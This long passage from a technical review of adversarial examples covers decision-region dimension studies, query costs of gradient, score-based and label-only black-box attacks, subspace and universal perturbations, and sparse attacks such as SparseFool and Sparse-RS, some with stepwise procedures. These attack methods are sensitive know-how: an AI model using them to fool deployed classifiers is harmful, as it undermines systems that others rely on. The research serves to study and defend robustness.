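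Fifty directions is still less than 2% of the 3,072 available, which is consistent with a boundary nearly flat in most directions. *PubDef* (2023) generated 264 adversarial examples for a single image from several groups of source models. For three CIFAR-10 images, principal component analysis gave some evidence that the examples from robustly trained source models lay near a low-dimensional subspace, but an analysis of 264 points can detect at most 263 dimensions.

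### The 2026 study of confident regions

Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the dimension of decision regions. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of inputs to which the network assigns that class with more than 90% probability. To sample this set, they started from an image of uniformly random pixels and followed the gradient of the class's log-probability, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, until the probability passed 90%.

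For an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio of a million such samples was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for every class. The nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 80%, the participation ratio for a ResNet-50 was above 130,000 out of 150,528.

They found the same pattern in CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. A photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple description of it, and they required a score of 0.6. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

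Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to each class than people do. They argue that a region with so many dimensions passes close to every image, and illustrate this with an ellipsoid. Suppose it spans n of the d dimensions, its centre is a random point in the unit cube, and R is the root mean square of its radii. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is then about

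(d − n)/6 + max(0, √(n/6) − R)²

The average squared gap between two random points is 1/6 in each direction. A large enough ellipsoid closes this gap in the n directions it spans but leaves it unchanged in the other d − n.

For CIFAR-10, a ten-dimensional ellipsoid with long radii is at a squared distance of about 510, hardly less than the 512 between two random points. For an ellipsoid that spans all 3,072 dimensions, with radii between 6 and 30, their simulation gave about 50. (The formula gives only 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

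In this formula, a region's size matters as much as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 also spans all 3,072 dimensions, but it is at a squared distance of 468. The model doesn't explain why real adversarial examples are so close. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a change within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most about 1.7.

### Eighteen networks of different robustness

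If high-dimensional regions cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by accuracy under attack. Both estimates of dimension fell clearly as accuracy under attack rose. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 150, still far above the figures for photographs.

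The squared distance from a noise image to the sampled point in the region also followed the prediction, falling from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions to near zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and rose and fell with those from noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. The researchers left out networks with hidden gradients, which make sampling harder, and the search failed for two combinations of network and class.

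Most of the samples look like noise to a person, including all those from a network with 43% accuracy under attack, whose regions had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016. Recognisable images appeared only in the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. A network with 71% accuracy under attack produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and one with 60% accuracy produced a dog and a horse from regions with ratios of 307 and 289. But even for the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation were barely closer to those of photographs than chance would predict.

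These are correlations across networks, most of which were made robust by some form of adversarial training, which may lower the dimension and improve the robustness separately. Tanay and Griffin's images with a black or white right half show that a high-dimensional region need not be close to the data. Their classifier depends only on the average brightness of the right half, so slightly darkening or lightening that half of a noise image can move it into a region where the classifier is confident. The resulting images would vary in nearly all 10,000 dimensions, yet a real image from either class has to change by an ℓ2 distance of about 35 to reach the boundary.

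### How much of the estimate comes from the starting noise

An ordinary network becomes confident after only a tiny change to a noise image, so each sample is still almost identical to the noise it started from. The participation ratio of a million unaltered noise images would be about d/(1 + d/1,000,000), which is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. The reported figures for the ordinary networks, about 3,060 and above 130,000, are what one would expect if the estimator measured the starting noise. The experiment does establish that, for these networks, nearly every noise image is close to the confident region of every class.

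For robust networks, the search must move much further, and the samples lose most of their resemblance to the starting noise. A low participation ratio then means that searches from different starting points end at similar images. This could be because the region is narrow or because gradient ascent tends to reach only certain parts of it. The researchers sometimes changed the optimiser or added noise or momentum, mostly for the more robust networks, so they did not sample all 18 networks in exactly the same way.

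In the strict sense, the dimension of the confident regions can't differ between these networks. If a network's output varies continuously, any input with a probability above 90% can change slightly in every direction and stay above 90%, so every non-empty confident region has the full input dimension d. The set of images that people recognise also has dimension d, because people still recognise a photograph after an invisible change to any of its pixels. A dataset of photographs contains almost none of these variants, and it doesn't contain the drawings, blurred pictures and unusual views that people would also recognise.

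Adding such variants might not change the estimate much. If every CIFAR-10 photograph came with random noise of 0.05 per pixel, the set would extend in all 3,072 dimensions, but its participation ratio would rise only from 10 to about 11. The choice of samples has a much larger effect. Ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so most of these photographs are in the networks' confident regions too. Sampling the regions by collecting such photographs would give a participation ratio of about 10, as for people. The comparison between 3,060 and 10 therefore largely compares altered noise with photographs. People, unlike ordinary networks, don't see a cat in the altered noise, but the ratio of the two dimensions doesn't measure how much people and networks differ in this respect.

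An earlier method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), starts from a training image of another class instead of noise and searches for the target class within a random flat subspace through that image. In three dimensions, a random line usually misses another line but meets a plane. More generally, a random subspace usually meets a flat surface only if their dimensions add up to at least the input dimension d. Subtracting the dimension of the smallest subspace in which the search succeeds from d therefore gives an estimate of the region's dimension. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, subspaces of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so the estimated dimension of each of the ten regions is above 3,000.

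This supports the high figure for ordinary networks, but the method's estimate depends on how wide the region appears from the starting image. A nearby region covers a wider range of directions than a distant one of the same shape and size, so the method assigns it a higher dimension. Part of the link between dimension and closeness therefore comes from the method itself.

Fort and colleagues also found that networks with higher accuracy, and those that coped better with corrupted images, had higher-dimensional regions. In the 2026 study, however, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions. The results may be compatible, because resistance to corruption such as blur or random noise is different from resistance to a deliberate attack. But they show that networks with lower-dimensional regions are not more robust in every sense.

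## The cost of searching with and without gradients

Fort and colleagues needed fewer than 72 random dimensions to reach every class of their CIFAR-10 network, but they used its gradients to guide the search. Without gradients, changing the label of one image may take a hundred queries, or more than anyone could make. The number of queries needed depends less on the input dimension d than on what each query reveals and what the searcher already knows.

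### With the gradient

White-box search relies on backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, which works backwards from the score to the inputs. One backward pass computes all d components of the gradient in about the time of a few ordinary evaluations. Each pass takes longer on a larger image, but the search doesn't need more passes.

If the network is linear near the input, one pass almost completes the search. Suppose the current label's score exceeds the runner-up's by g, and let w be the gradient of the runner-up's score minus that of the current label's. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shortest ℓ2 change that closes the gap is then (g/‖w‖²)·w. Real networks are not exactly linear, so most attacks take a short step, compute a new gradient and repeat. The number of steps depends on how much the gradient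 changes along the way. In the random networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied, a single step is enough however large d is.

### Trying directions at random

At the other extreme, a searcher could pick a random direction, move the full length of the budget and check the label. Suppose the boundary is flat and the ℓ2 budget is twice the distance to it. A direction then works only if it is within 60 degrees of the shortest path to the boundary. In d dimensions, the share of such directions is below 0.75^(d/2), by a geometric bound that Dohmatob and colleagues use for slices of a ball.

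Suppose the decision boundary is flat, and a search without gradients tries steps in random directions from the original input, each twice as long as the shortest distance to the boundary. For a loan application with ten inputs, about 6% of these steps cross the boundary, so the search needs about 17 tries on average. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 inputs, about one step in 10^9,406 crosses it. Making each step five times longer raises the share only to about one in 10^330.

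### Estimating the gradient from scores

In blind sampling, a query that doesn't change the label doesn't help choose the next one. If the model also returns its scores, a query can be useful long before the label changes, because a small step in half of all directions moves the score the right way. To estimate the slope of the score along a direction u, the searcher moves the input a small distance h along u, subtracts the old score from the new one and divides by h.

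Each slope gives one linear equation for the d unknown entries of the gradient, so recovering all of them takes d independent directions and d + 1 queries, counting the one for the original input. *There Are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) gives the example of an ImageNet network with 268,203 inputs, for which this takes too many queries to be practical. Choosing the directions more cleverly doesn't help if the gradient could be anything, because k slopes give no information about the part of the gradient perpendicular to all k directions.

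The searcher rarely needs the whole gradient, though. On average, k perpendicular random directions capture k/d of its squared length, so a change built from them has about √(k/d) of its length along the gradient. If M is the ℓ2 distance to a flat boundary and ε is the budget, the change crosses the boundary once k reaches about

k = d(M/ε)²

For the 224 × 224 image, this gives:

| Budget as a multiple of M | Random tries needed | Queries needed to estimate enough of the gradient |
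|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^9,406 | 37,632 |
| 10 | 10^330 | 1,505 |
| 100 | 19,000 | 15 |

Scores thus reduce the search effort from exponential in d to proportional to d, if the ratio of M to ε stays fixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spanning attack*, cite general convergence results for gradient-free optimisation in which the effort is proportional to d, and conjecture that the number of queries depends on d too.

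Guarantees that assume less about the model are more pessimistic. A theorem in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how fast the loss can change. For an undefended model, it gives a number of steps that is sufficient even in the worst case, though actual attacks need far fewer. This number grows as d³ if everything else stays fixed.

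### Why the count need not grow with d

M/ε usually doesn't stay fixed as images get larger. If the budget is an MSE of γ, its ℓ2 length is √(γd), and the formula becomes

k = M²/γ

The input dimension cancels out. A larger image has more directions to test, but it also has a larger ℓ2 budget, so a less accurate gradient estimate is enough.

d can still affect the number of queries through M. In the worked example with weights unrelated to the image, M is 1 for every d. Moving each input by 0.01 gives an MSE of 0.0001, so the attack needs about 10,000 queries whether d is 20,000 or 20 million. If the weights instead match a pattern that runs through the whole image, M² grows in proportion to d, and so does the number of queries.

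The photographs of food fall in between. For the most robust networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested, the ℓ2 distance rose from 1.97 at 64 pixels a side to 5.22 at 400. The formula predicts that, at a fixed MSE budget, a score-based attack would need seven times as many queries at the larger size, although d grows 39-fold. Nobody has tested this prediction on those networks.

Measurements on other networks are consistent with the number of queries growing weakly with d. In October 2026 Javeri and colleagues ran several score-based attacks on 1,000 images from each of two datasets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack, which alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help, succeeded on 99.4% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, after 112 queries on average. Against an ImageNet network, where d is 49 times larger,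 it succeeded on 99.5% after 134. Bandits, which uses earlier gradient estimates to start new ones, needed 186 queries on CIFAR-10 and 252 on ImageNet, but its success rate fell from 98% to 87%.

These averages exclude failed attacks, and the two networks differ in much more than d. An ImageNet network also has 1,000 labels instead of ten, so the input may be closer to a wrong label. Square Attack has another advantage over random directions because image networks tend to respond to patches. The attacks date from 2019 and 2020, so lower figures may now be possible.

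### Estimating only the signs

With an ℓ∞ budget, the best change to a linear score depends only on the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose each query returned the number of correct signs in a guess of all d. That number has d + 1 possible values, so it would provide at most log₂(d + 1) bits, while specifying all the signs takes d bits. Finding them all would therefore take at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries, or about 8,750 for the 224 × 224 image.

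No known method reaches that minimum with real scores. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's method, SignHunter, starts from a random guess and flips every sign, keeping the flip if the loss rises. It then does the same with the first half of the inputs, the second half, each quarter and so on. Recovering every sign this way can take 2d to 4d queries, more than the d + 1 needed to flip the signs one by one.

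SignHunter usually succeeds long before that, because flipping a large block can correct many signs at once. If all gradient entries are equally large and the first guess is right for one half of the inputs and wrong for the other, three queries are enough. On an ordinary network for handwritten digits, where d is 784, the attack needed 12 queries on average. In Javeri and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it needed 230 and succeeded on 99% of images.

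An attacker can succeed without knowing the sign of every gradient entry. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested the fast gradient sign method with partly correct signs on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Getting the signs right for the largest 30% of gradient entries was enough to make the networks misclassify about 70% of the images.

### Searching with labels alone

Some models return only a label. Far from the decision boundary, nearly every small change leaves the label unchanged, so the searcher learns almost nothing. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image the model already labels differently, such as a very noisy copy of the original. A binary search along the line between the two images finds a point on the boundary. The attack then tests small random changes around that point and records which ones change the label. The average of the changes that cross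 the boundary, minus the average of those that don't, gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack uses this estimate to move closer to the original image, then repeats the process.

At a flat boundary, getting labels instead of scores makes little difference to the estimate. If k is much smaller than d, a label-only search needs only π/2, or about 1.6, times as many tests to reach the same accuracy. The binary search adds few queries. For a 224 × 224 image, a test change of length 1 moves only about 0.0026 towards or away from the boundary, so the starting point must be about that close to it. Getting there from 50 away takes about 15 queries. More of the extra queries are probably needed because the attack starts far from the original and must renew its estimate as it moves along a curved boundary.

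In practice, label-only search has needed roughly ten times as many queries as score-based search. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) reviewed the query counts reported for ImageNet. Early score-based attacks took hundreds of thousands of queries per image, and by 2020 the best took fewer than a thousand. One of the first label-only attacks took about a million, and later ones took between a few thousand and tens of thousands.

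Maho and colleagues' own attack, SurFree, uses no queries to estimate a gradient. It picks a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original image x to a boundary point b. The line and the direction define a plane. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on that line closest to x lies on the circle whose diameter is the segment from x to b. SurFree tries a few points on the circle, then uses a binary search to find where the label changes. That point becomes the new b, and SurFree picks another direction. With a flat boundary, going through all d − 1 perpendicular directions would reach the closest point exactly, so the number of queries needed for an exact answer is again proportional to d.

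Stopping the search early leaves a longer change. On 350 ImageNet photographs, the average ℓ2 length was 17.4 after 100 queries, 10.2 after 1,000 and 2.7 after 10,000. The best of the three rival methods, QEBA, which does estimate gradients, reached 2.1 after 10,000. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, a change of length 10.2 alters each one by nearly seven brightness steps, and a change of length 2.1 by about one and a half.

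### How the number of directions affects the budget

Both kinds of search take less work if the input may move in only k directions instead of d, where k is not the dimension of the data. But the best change within those directions is longer than the best change overall.

Godfrey and colleagues found a simple law for how much longer. When they allowed changes in k random directions, the success rate of a gradient attack with an ℓp budget of ε depended almost entirely on

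ε(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Keeping the same success rate with 1% of the directions requires a perturbation budget 100 times as large under the ℓ∞ norm, where q is 1, but only 10 times as large under the ℓ2 norm, where q is 2.

The law can be derived from a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker can change only k of the d inputs, chosen at random. The smallest change that cancels the score has an ℓp norm equal to the score divided by the ℓq norm of the weights on those k inputs. The qth power of that ℓq norm is a sum of k terms instead of d, so on average it is k/d of its full value. The norm therefore shrinks to about (k/d)^(1/q) of its full value, and the smallest change grows by a factor of about (d/k)^(1/q).

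Godfrey and colleagues tested the law on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawing a new random subspace for each image. The curves of success against budget varied greatly with k, but nearly coincided once the researchers multiplied each budget by (k/d)^(1/q). They had to adjust the attack's step size to the budget and, for ℓ∞, to k, because standard steps were sometimes too short to use the whole budget.

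The law can be used to predict the risk from partial access. For example, an attacker who controls 50 of a model's 500 inputs should have the same success rate as one who controls all 500 with a tenth of the ℓ∞ budget. However, pixel values are bounded. An ℓ∞ change of 1/255 to every value corresponds to a change of 100/255 to 1% of them, which is often possible, but 8/255 corresponds to 800/255, more than three times the range from black to white.

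For an ℓ1 budget the exponent 1/q is zero, so the law predicts that k makes no difference. This prediction partly failed because the best ℓ1 change to a linear score alters only the input with the largest weight, and a small random subset may not contain an input with a weight nearly that large.

These results favour the linear explanation of adversarial examples over concentration of measure. Godfrey and colleagues replaced d with k in the bounds of Shafahi and colleagues and got a success rate that doesn't depend on k for ℓ2 or ℓ∞. They don't call the results inconsistent with the bounds, because the bounds come from a chain of inequalities and aren't meant to predict success rates.

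### Which directions to choose

Restricting black-box search to a random k-dimensional subspace doesn't make it more efficient. Estimating the gradient takes k queries instead of the d needed in the full space, but the change to the input has to be √(d/k) times as long in ℓ2 norm. Testing only k random directions in the full space could give the same result.

In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) limited a score-based attack on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, to a random subspace. The attack's failure rate and query counts barely changed once the subspace had more than 500 dimensions. They took this as evidence that the problem has fewer dimensions than the images. But the attack used two queries per direction and stopped after 2,000 queries, so it could never test more than 1,000 directions, which may explain part of the result.

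A subspace saves queries only if it contains more of the gradient than a random one would. Dohmatob and colleagues formalized this requirement by defining a subspace as viable with overlap α if, for all but a fraction δ of inputs, at least a share α of the gradient's length lies within it. In a linear model, changes within a subspace perpendicular to the gradient can't alter the label.

For classifiers whose gradients change smoothly, they proved that the share of inputs an attacker can relabel within such a subspace is at least

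P(margin ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ

γ is the share of inputs where the gradient is weak, and the margin is the score divided by the gradient's length. The bound holds only up to a budget that shrinks as α falls or as the gradient changes faster.

A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space has an overlap of about √(k/d), as in Godfrey and colleagues' law for ℓ2. For the 224 × 224 image, 388 random directions give an overlap of about 0.05, so the change must be about 20 times as long as the shortest change. If the shortest change has length 1 and the image has length 388, the longer change is still about a twentieth of the image's length. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, a 2019 attack that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time and altered as few as 1,665 random coordinates of ImageNet pictures.

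Much smaller subspaces can work if the gradients at different inputs point in similar directions. To find one, Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradient direction at many inputs and took the k directions along which these vary most. Let s be the share of the variation that those k directions capture. They proved that, if α is below √s, the subspace has an overlap of at least α for all but at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of inputs. If s is 0.9, for example, at least 87% of inputs have an overlap of 0.5 or more. A random subspace would need a quarter of all directions, or 37,632 for the image, to reach that overlap.

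This calculation uses the model's own gradients, which a black-box searcher doesn't have. Yan and colleagues used gradients from other networks instead, recalculating them at every step. On both datasets their method needed far fewer queries than two earlier ones, NES (which averages over random directions) and Bandits:

| Method | CIFAR-10: mean queries | Median | Failures | ImageNet: mean queries | Median | Failures |
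|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,882 | 1,300 | 3.5% | 1,427 | 800 | 19.3% |
| Bandits | 713 | 266 | 1.2% | 887 | 222 | 4.2% |
| Gradients from other networks | 392 | 60 | 0.3% | 462 | 96 | 1.1% |

The medians are much lower than the means because a few difficult images account for most of the queries. The table leaves out the training of the other networks, which took 75,000 labelled images for ImageNet.

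Wang and colleagues needed fewer than 1,000 unlabelled images. They limited existing attacks to the subspace that these images span, which typically cut the number of queries by more than half and raised the success rate. They justify the method with a theorem about nearest-neighbour classifiers. The smallest change that alters such a classifier's output is always a combination of the training inputs, because moving perpendicular to those inputs doesn't change which one is nearest, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiment. For neural networks, the method has only experimental support.

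For photographs, even a general preference for smooth changes can help. Maho and colleagues limited SurFree to the lower half of an image's frequencies, which halves the number of dimensions. The average change after 1,000 queries fell only from 17.2 to 15.4 when they computed the frequencies over the whole picture, but it fell to 10.7 when they used blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG does. Both subspaces have the same number of dimensions, so the difference comes from which directions they contain.

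### One change for many inputs

A universal perturbation is the case where k is 1. It works if the gradients at many inputs have a sizeable component along one shared direction.

Dohmatob and colleagues looked for such directions in small networks, including a convolutional network trained to tell the digits 0 and 8 apart. They computed the gradient direction at 1,000 inputs and found that one direction accounted for much more of the variation among the gradients than any other. When they moved new inputs along it, the share of labels that changed grew rapidly with the budget and always stayed above their theoretical lower bound. The attacker computes the gradients once and then needs no further queries to attack a new image.

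They also proved that, under strong assumptions, universal perturbations exist even without shared gradients. Suppose one label covers a ball of radius 1, the other label covers everything outside it, and the inputs are spread evenly through the ball. A shift of length ε in any fixed direction then moves at least 1 − e^(−dε²/8) of the inputs out of the ball. For d = 150,528, a shift of 0.02 moves out more than 99.9% of them. This is because nearly every point in a high-dimensional ball lies close to the surface, in a direction from the center nearly perpendicular to the shift, so a small shift moves it outside.

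A similar theorem holds for bounded regions of any shape, although the direction may matter there. It still requires the inputs to be spread evenly through the region, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The theorem therefore explains little about universal perturbations for photographs, which are more plausibly caused by the shared gradient directions.

### Low-rank search in 2026

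In April 2026 Liu and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank, meaning that the perturbations lie in a space with far fewer than d dimensions. Their proof starts from the fact that a network with C labels has C scores, each with its own gradient. Every step of a gradient attack is a combination of these C gradients, so it lies in a space of at most C dimensions. For a network that recognises 200 species of birds, the space has at most 200 dimensions instead of 150,528.

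This is true of any differentiable classifier, but by itself it doesn't help a black-box searcher much. The C gradients differ from image to image and from step to step, and finding them takes most of the effort in the search. The proof doesn't show that different images share a small subspace.

Liu and colleagues measured a different kind of rank. They treated each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix of pixels and used singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns. Keeping the strongest 20% of the patterns raised the median ℓ2 length of a successful attack only from 2.27 to 2.44. But for a 224 × 224 image, specifying 45 freely chosen patterns still takes about 18,000 numbers per channel, 36% of the original 50,176. The result therefore shows that perturbations have some spatial regularity, but it doesn't show that they have only a few hundred dimensions.

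The practical method is more convincing. Liu and colleagues computed gradients on about 9,000 ImageNet photographs with a publicly available network and used them to train an autoencoder, which learned to produce realistic gradients from a small set of numbers. Existing black-box attacks then drew their random directions from the autoencoder instead of from the full space. The table shows the median ℓ2 change that HopSkipJump, a label-only attack from 2020, found with and without this help:

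| Images and network | Full space | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 |
| Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 |

On the birds, the ordinary attack took about 10,000 queries to find changes of length 2 or less for a third of the images. The version with the autoencoder took fewer than 1,000. This is the largest saving the paper highlights, and it was measured on only 100 images. The gain on cars was small.

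The autoencoder also helped when its training photographs had little to do with the target. For a bird network trained from scratch, the median change was 1.81 without an autoencoder, about 0.6 with one trained on ImageNet photographs, and about 0.76 with one trained on pictures of faces.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with about 9,000 principal components of the same gradients, the attack did no better than in the full space, so the smaller number of dimensions can't be the whole reason the autoencoder helped. The autoencoder seems to contain information about what gradients look like, which the attack would otherwise have to get through queries.

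### Lower bounds on the number of queries

All these counts are upper limits, since a better attack might need fewer queries. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proved lower limits for label-only search. Its attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of the data, the true label of every possible input and the algorithm that trained the classifier, but not the training examples or any random choices made during training.

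The attacker first makes q queries, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, and must then choose a change for every possible input without further queries. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker can, 99% of the time, cause at least half as many errors as the best white-box attack.

Głuch and Urbanke's lower bounds on the number of queries apply to a different task from attacking one image. Square Attack used 112 queries on CIFAR-10 to find a single adversarial example, and the next image required new queries. Such an attack can use fewer queries per image than the lower bounds without contradicting them.

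Their proof counts the possible sequences of answers. An attacker who makes q yes-or-no queries can receive at most 2^q different sequences, and so can choose among at most 2^q plans of attack. Suppose that any single plan works against at most a fraction p of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then 2^q plans together work against at most a fraction 2^q·p, so succeeding 99% of the time requires q ≥ log₂(0.99/p). If p is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The more unpredictable the decision boundary is, the smaller p becomes.

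Nearest-neighbour classifiers have very unpredictable boundaries, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on the training examples near it. Głuch and Urbanke studied a task with two inputs and two classes that lie on parallel line segments. They proved that to come close to the best white-box attack, an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to m, the number of training examples. The attacker learns nothing about distant parts of the boundary from a query in one place, and so has to explore all of it.

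Głuch and Urbanke expect a linear classifier on the same task to need only a constant number of queries, since two binary searches find two points on its boundary, which determine the whole line. The input dimension is 2 in both cases. The number of queries therefore depends on how many independent facts determine the boundary, and d matters only if increasing it increases that number. They conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions.

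On the concentric spheres, the number of queries does grow with d. A quadratic network's boundary there is an ellipsoid, and the data look the same from every direction, so the attacker can't know in advance how the ellipsoid is oriented. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries when the network has a constant error rate, such as 1%. They proved this only for a simpler set of errors, a single cap that covers 1% of one sphere and faces in a random direction. An attack on the cap with on the order of d queries also exists. It is a conjecture that quadratic networks are at least as hard to attack as the cap.

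There is a proof for very accurate networks. If the error rate is 2^(−k) or lower, an attacker needs at least on the order of k queries, provided that retraining the network changes where the errors fall. The bound can be loose. If errors are equally likely everywhere, and the error rate is one in ten billion without an attack and one half under attack, the bound is about 31 queries.

About d²/2 numbers describe the ellipsoid completely, or about 125,000 in 500 dimensions. This also suggests an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs. Głuch and Urbanke expect that an attack using on the order of d² queries exists, but they did not construct one.

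## Changing only a few inputs

Most of the searches described so far change every input a little. A sparse perturbation changes only a few inputs, but it may change those a lot. Its size is its ℓ0 norm, the number of inputs that change. For colour images, researchers count either colour values or pixels. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, so ten changed pixels can mean thirty changed values.

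The searcher has to choose which inputs to change as well as how to change them. A loan application with 20 features has 1,140 possible sets of three features. If each feature has nine other possible values, there are 831,060 ways to change exactly three, and a computer can try them all. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 2.8 × 10⁴⁰ possible sets of ten pixels. Checking a billion sets per second would take around 10²⁴ years, even if the searcher tried only one new colour per pixel.

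### The number of changes and their size

These counts overstate the difficulty. If the effects of different inputs add up, as in a linear classifier, one doesn't have to examine every set. Each input can lower the score by at most the size of its weight times the distance it can move before reaching the end of its range. One sorts the inputs by this product and changes them from the largest down until the score reaches zero. This gives exactly the fewest changes needed, and sorting 150,528 numbers takes a fraction of a second.

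The linear model also has a simple trade-off between the number of changes and their size. In the earlier worked example, the image has 150,528 values of typical size 1, every weight is +1 or −1, and the score is 388. If k values change equally, each has to move by 388/k:

| Values changed | Change to each | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 0.0026 | 388 | 1 |
| 15,053 (10%) | 0.026 | 388 | 3.2 |
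| 1,505 (1%) | 0.26 | 388 | 10 |
| 155 (0.1%) | 2.5 | 388 | 31 |
| 1 | 388 | 388 | 388 |

The last row is impossible. If the standard deviation of the pixel values is a fifth of the range, black and white are 5 units apart, and a mid-grey value can move by at most 2.5. Cancelling the score therefore requires changing about 155 mid-grey values. A typical score grows as √d while the range of each value stays the same, so the number of changes also grows as √d, and the share of the image changed shrinks as 1/√d.

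Uneven weights can greatly reduce the number of inputs that need to change. Suppose 100 of the weights have a size of 20 instead of 1. The typical score rises only from 388 to 436, but changing any one of the 100 inputs with large weights can now lower it by 50, so nine changes are enough instead of 155. An attacker who changes every input gains almost nothing from the large weights, since each value still has to move by 0.0029. The reduction depends on choosing the right inputs. A random 1% of the image would contain only about one of the 100, so Godfrey and colleagues' law for random subsets is of little use for predicting the best sparse change.

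Croce and Hein illustrate the trade-off with a photograph. Changing 0.04% of its pixels, with no limit on their colour, altered the label, but the changed pixels stood out clearly. They then let pixels change only in brightness, with a limit that depended on how much each pixel's neighbours varied, and allowed no change along straight horizontal or vertical edges. The attack then had to change 2.7% of the pixels, but the changes were hard to see. Attacks with these limits succeeded on 50% to 70% of images for networks with ordinary training.

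### Searching without a slope

The effects of different inputs in a neural network do not add up exactly, and finding the smallest ℓ0 change is NP-hard in general. Gradient descent also cannot minimize the ℓ0 count directly, because the count jumps when an input moves away from zero change and is flat everywhere else. Changing an input by 0.001 adds 1 to the count, and so does changing it by 0.9.

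One way round this is to minimise the ℓ1 norm instead, which in a linear model without limits on the inputs means changing just one input. The limits matter in practice. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, ran an ℓ1 attack on VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, without limiting the pixel values. The attack succeeded on almost every image and changed only 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the altered pixels back to the range from 0 to 255, the success rate fell to 13%.

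Their own method, SparseFool, takes the limits into account from the start:

1. Use an ordinary ℓ2 attack to find a nearby image just across the decision boundary. Treat the boundary there as flat, and compute its weight for each input.
2. Take the input with the largest weight and move it just far enough to reach the flat boundary.
3. If the input reaches the end of its range first, leave it there and move the input with the next largest weight. Continue until the image reaches the flat boundary.
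4. Check the network's label. If it is still the original one, because the real boundary is curved, return to step 1 with the altered image.

For example, suppose the score has to fall by 3, the largest weights are 2, 1.5 and 1, and each input can move by up to 0.8. Moving the first two inputs by the full 0.8 lowers the score by 1.6 and 1.2, so the third has to move only 0.2.

SparseFool changed the labels of all 4,000 ImageNet test photographs on each of four networks. It altered a median of 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels and took 5 to 10 seconds per image. Setting about the same number of randomly chosen values to black or white changed the label of only 10% to 18% of images. But SparseFool does not always find the sparsest change. It ranks inputs by weight alone, so it may choose an input that has a large weight but is already too close to the limit of its allowed range to change much.

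A greedy search avoids the linear approximation by measuring the effect of each change directly. It tests every pixel, keeps the best change and repeats. Croce and Hein thought this took too much computation, and a poor early choice can also make the rest of the search less effective. Their CornerSearch makes only one pass over the pixels, testing each in the eight colours where red, green and blue are fully on or off. It then ranks these changes and tries random combinations of them, drawn mostly from the top of the ranking. The first pass alone takes about 401,000 queries for a 224 × 224 image.

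*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses random search to attack a network by changing a fixed number of pixels. It starts by giving randomly chosen pixels random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of them, changes the same number of others, and keeps the new image only if the network's score moves in the attack's favour. The number of pixels swapped shrinks over time. With 150 pixels, the attack succeeded on every image against VGG-16, taking a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. With 50 pixels, the network was wrong on 98.2% of images, including those it had misclassified before the attack, compared with 87.0% for the best white-box attack tested.

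They also analysed why so few queries can be enough. Take a linear model with d inputs that are each 0 or 1, and suppose that any k of the m most useful inputs will do. If each query swaps one input, the expected number of queries is

(d − k)k · Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1

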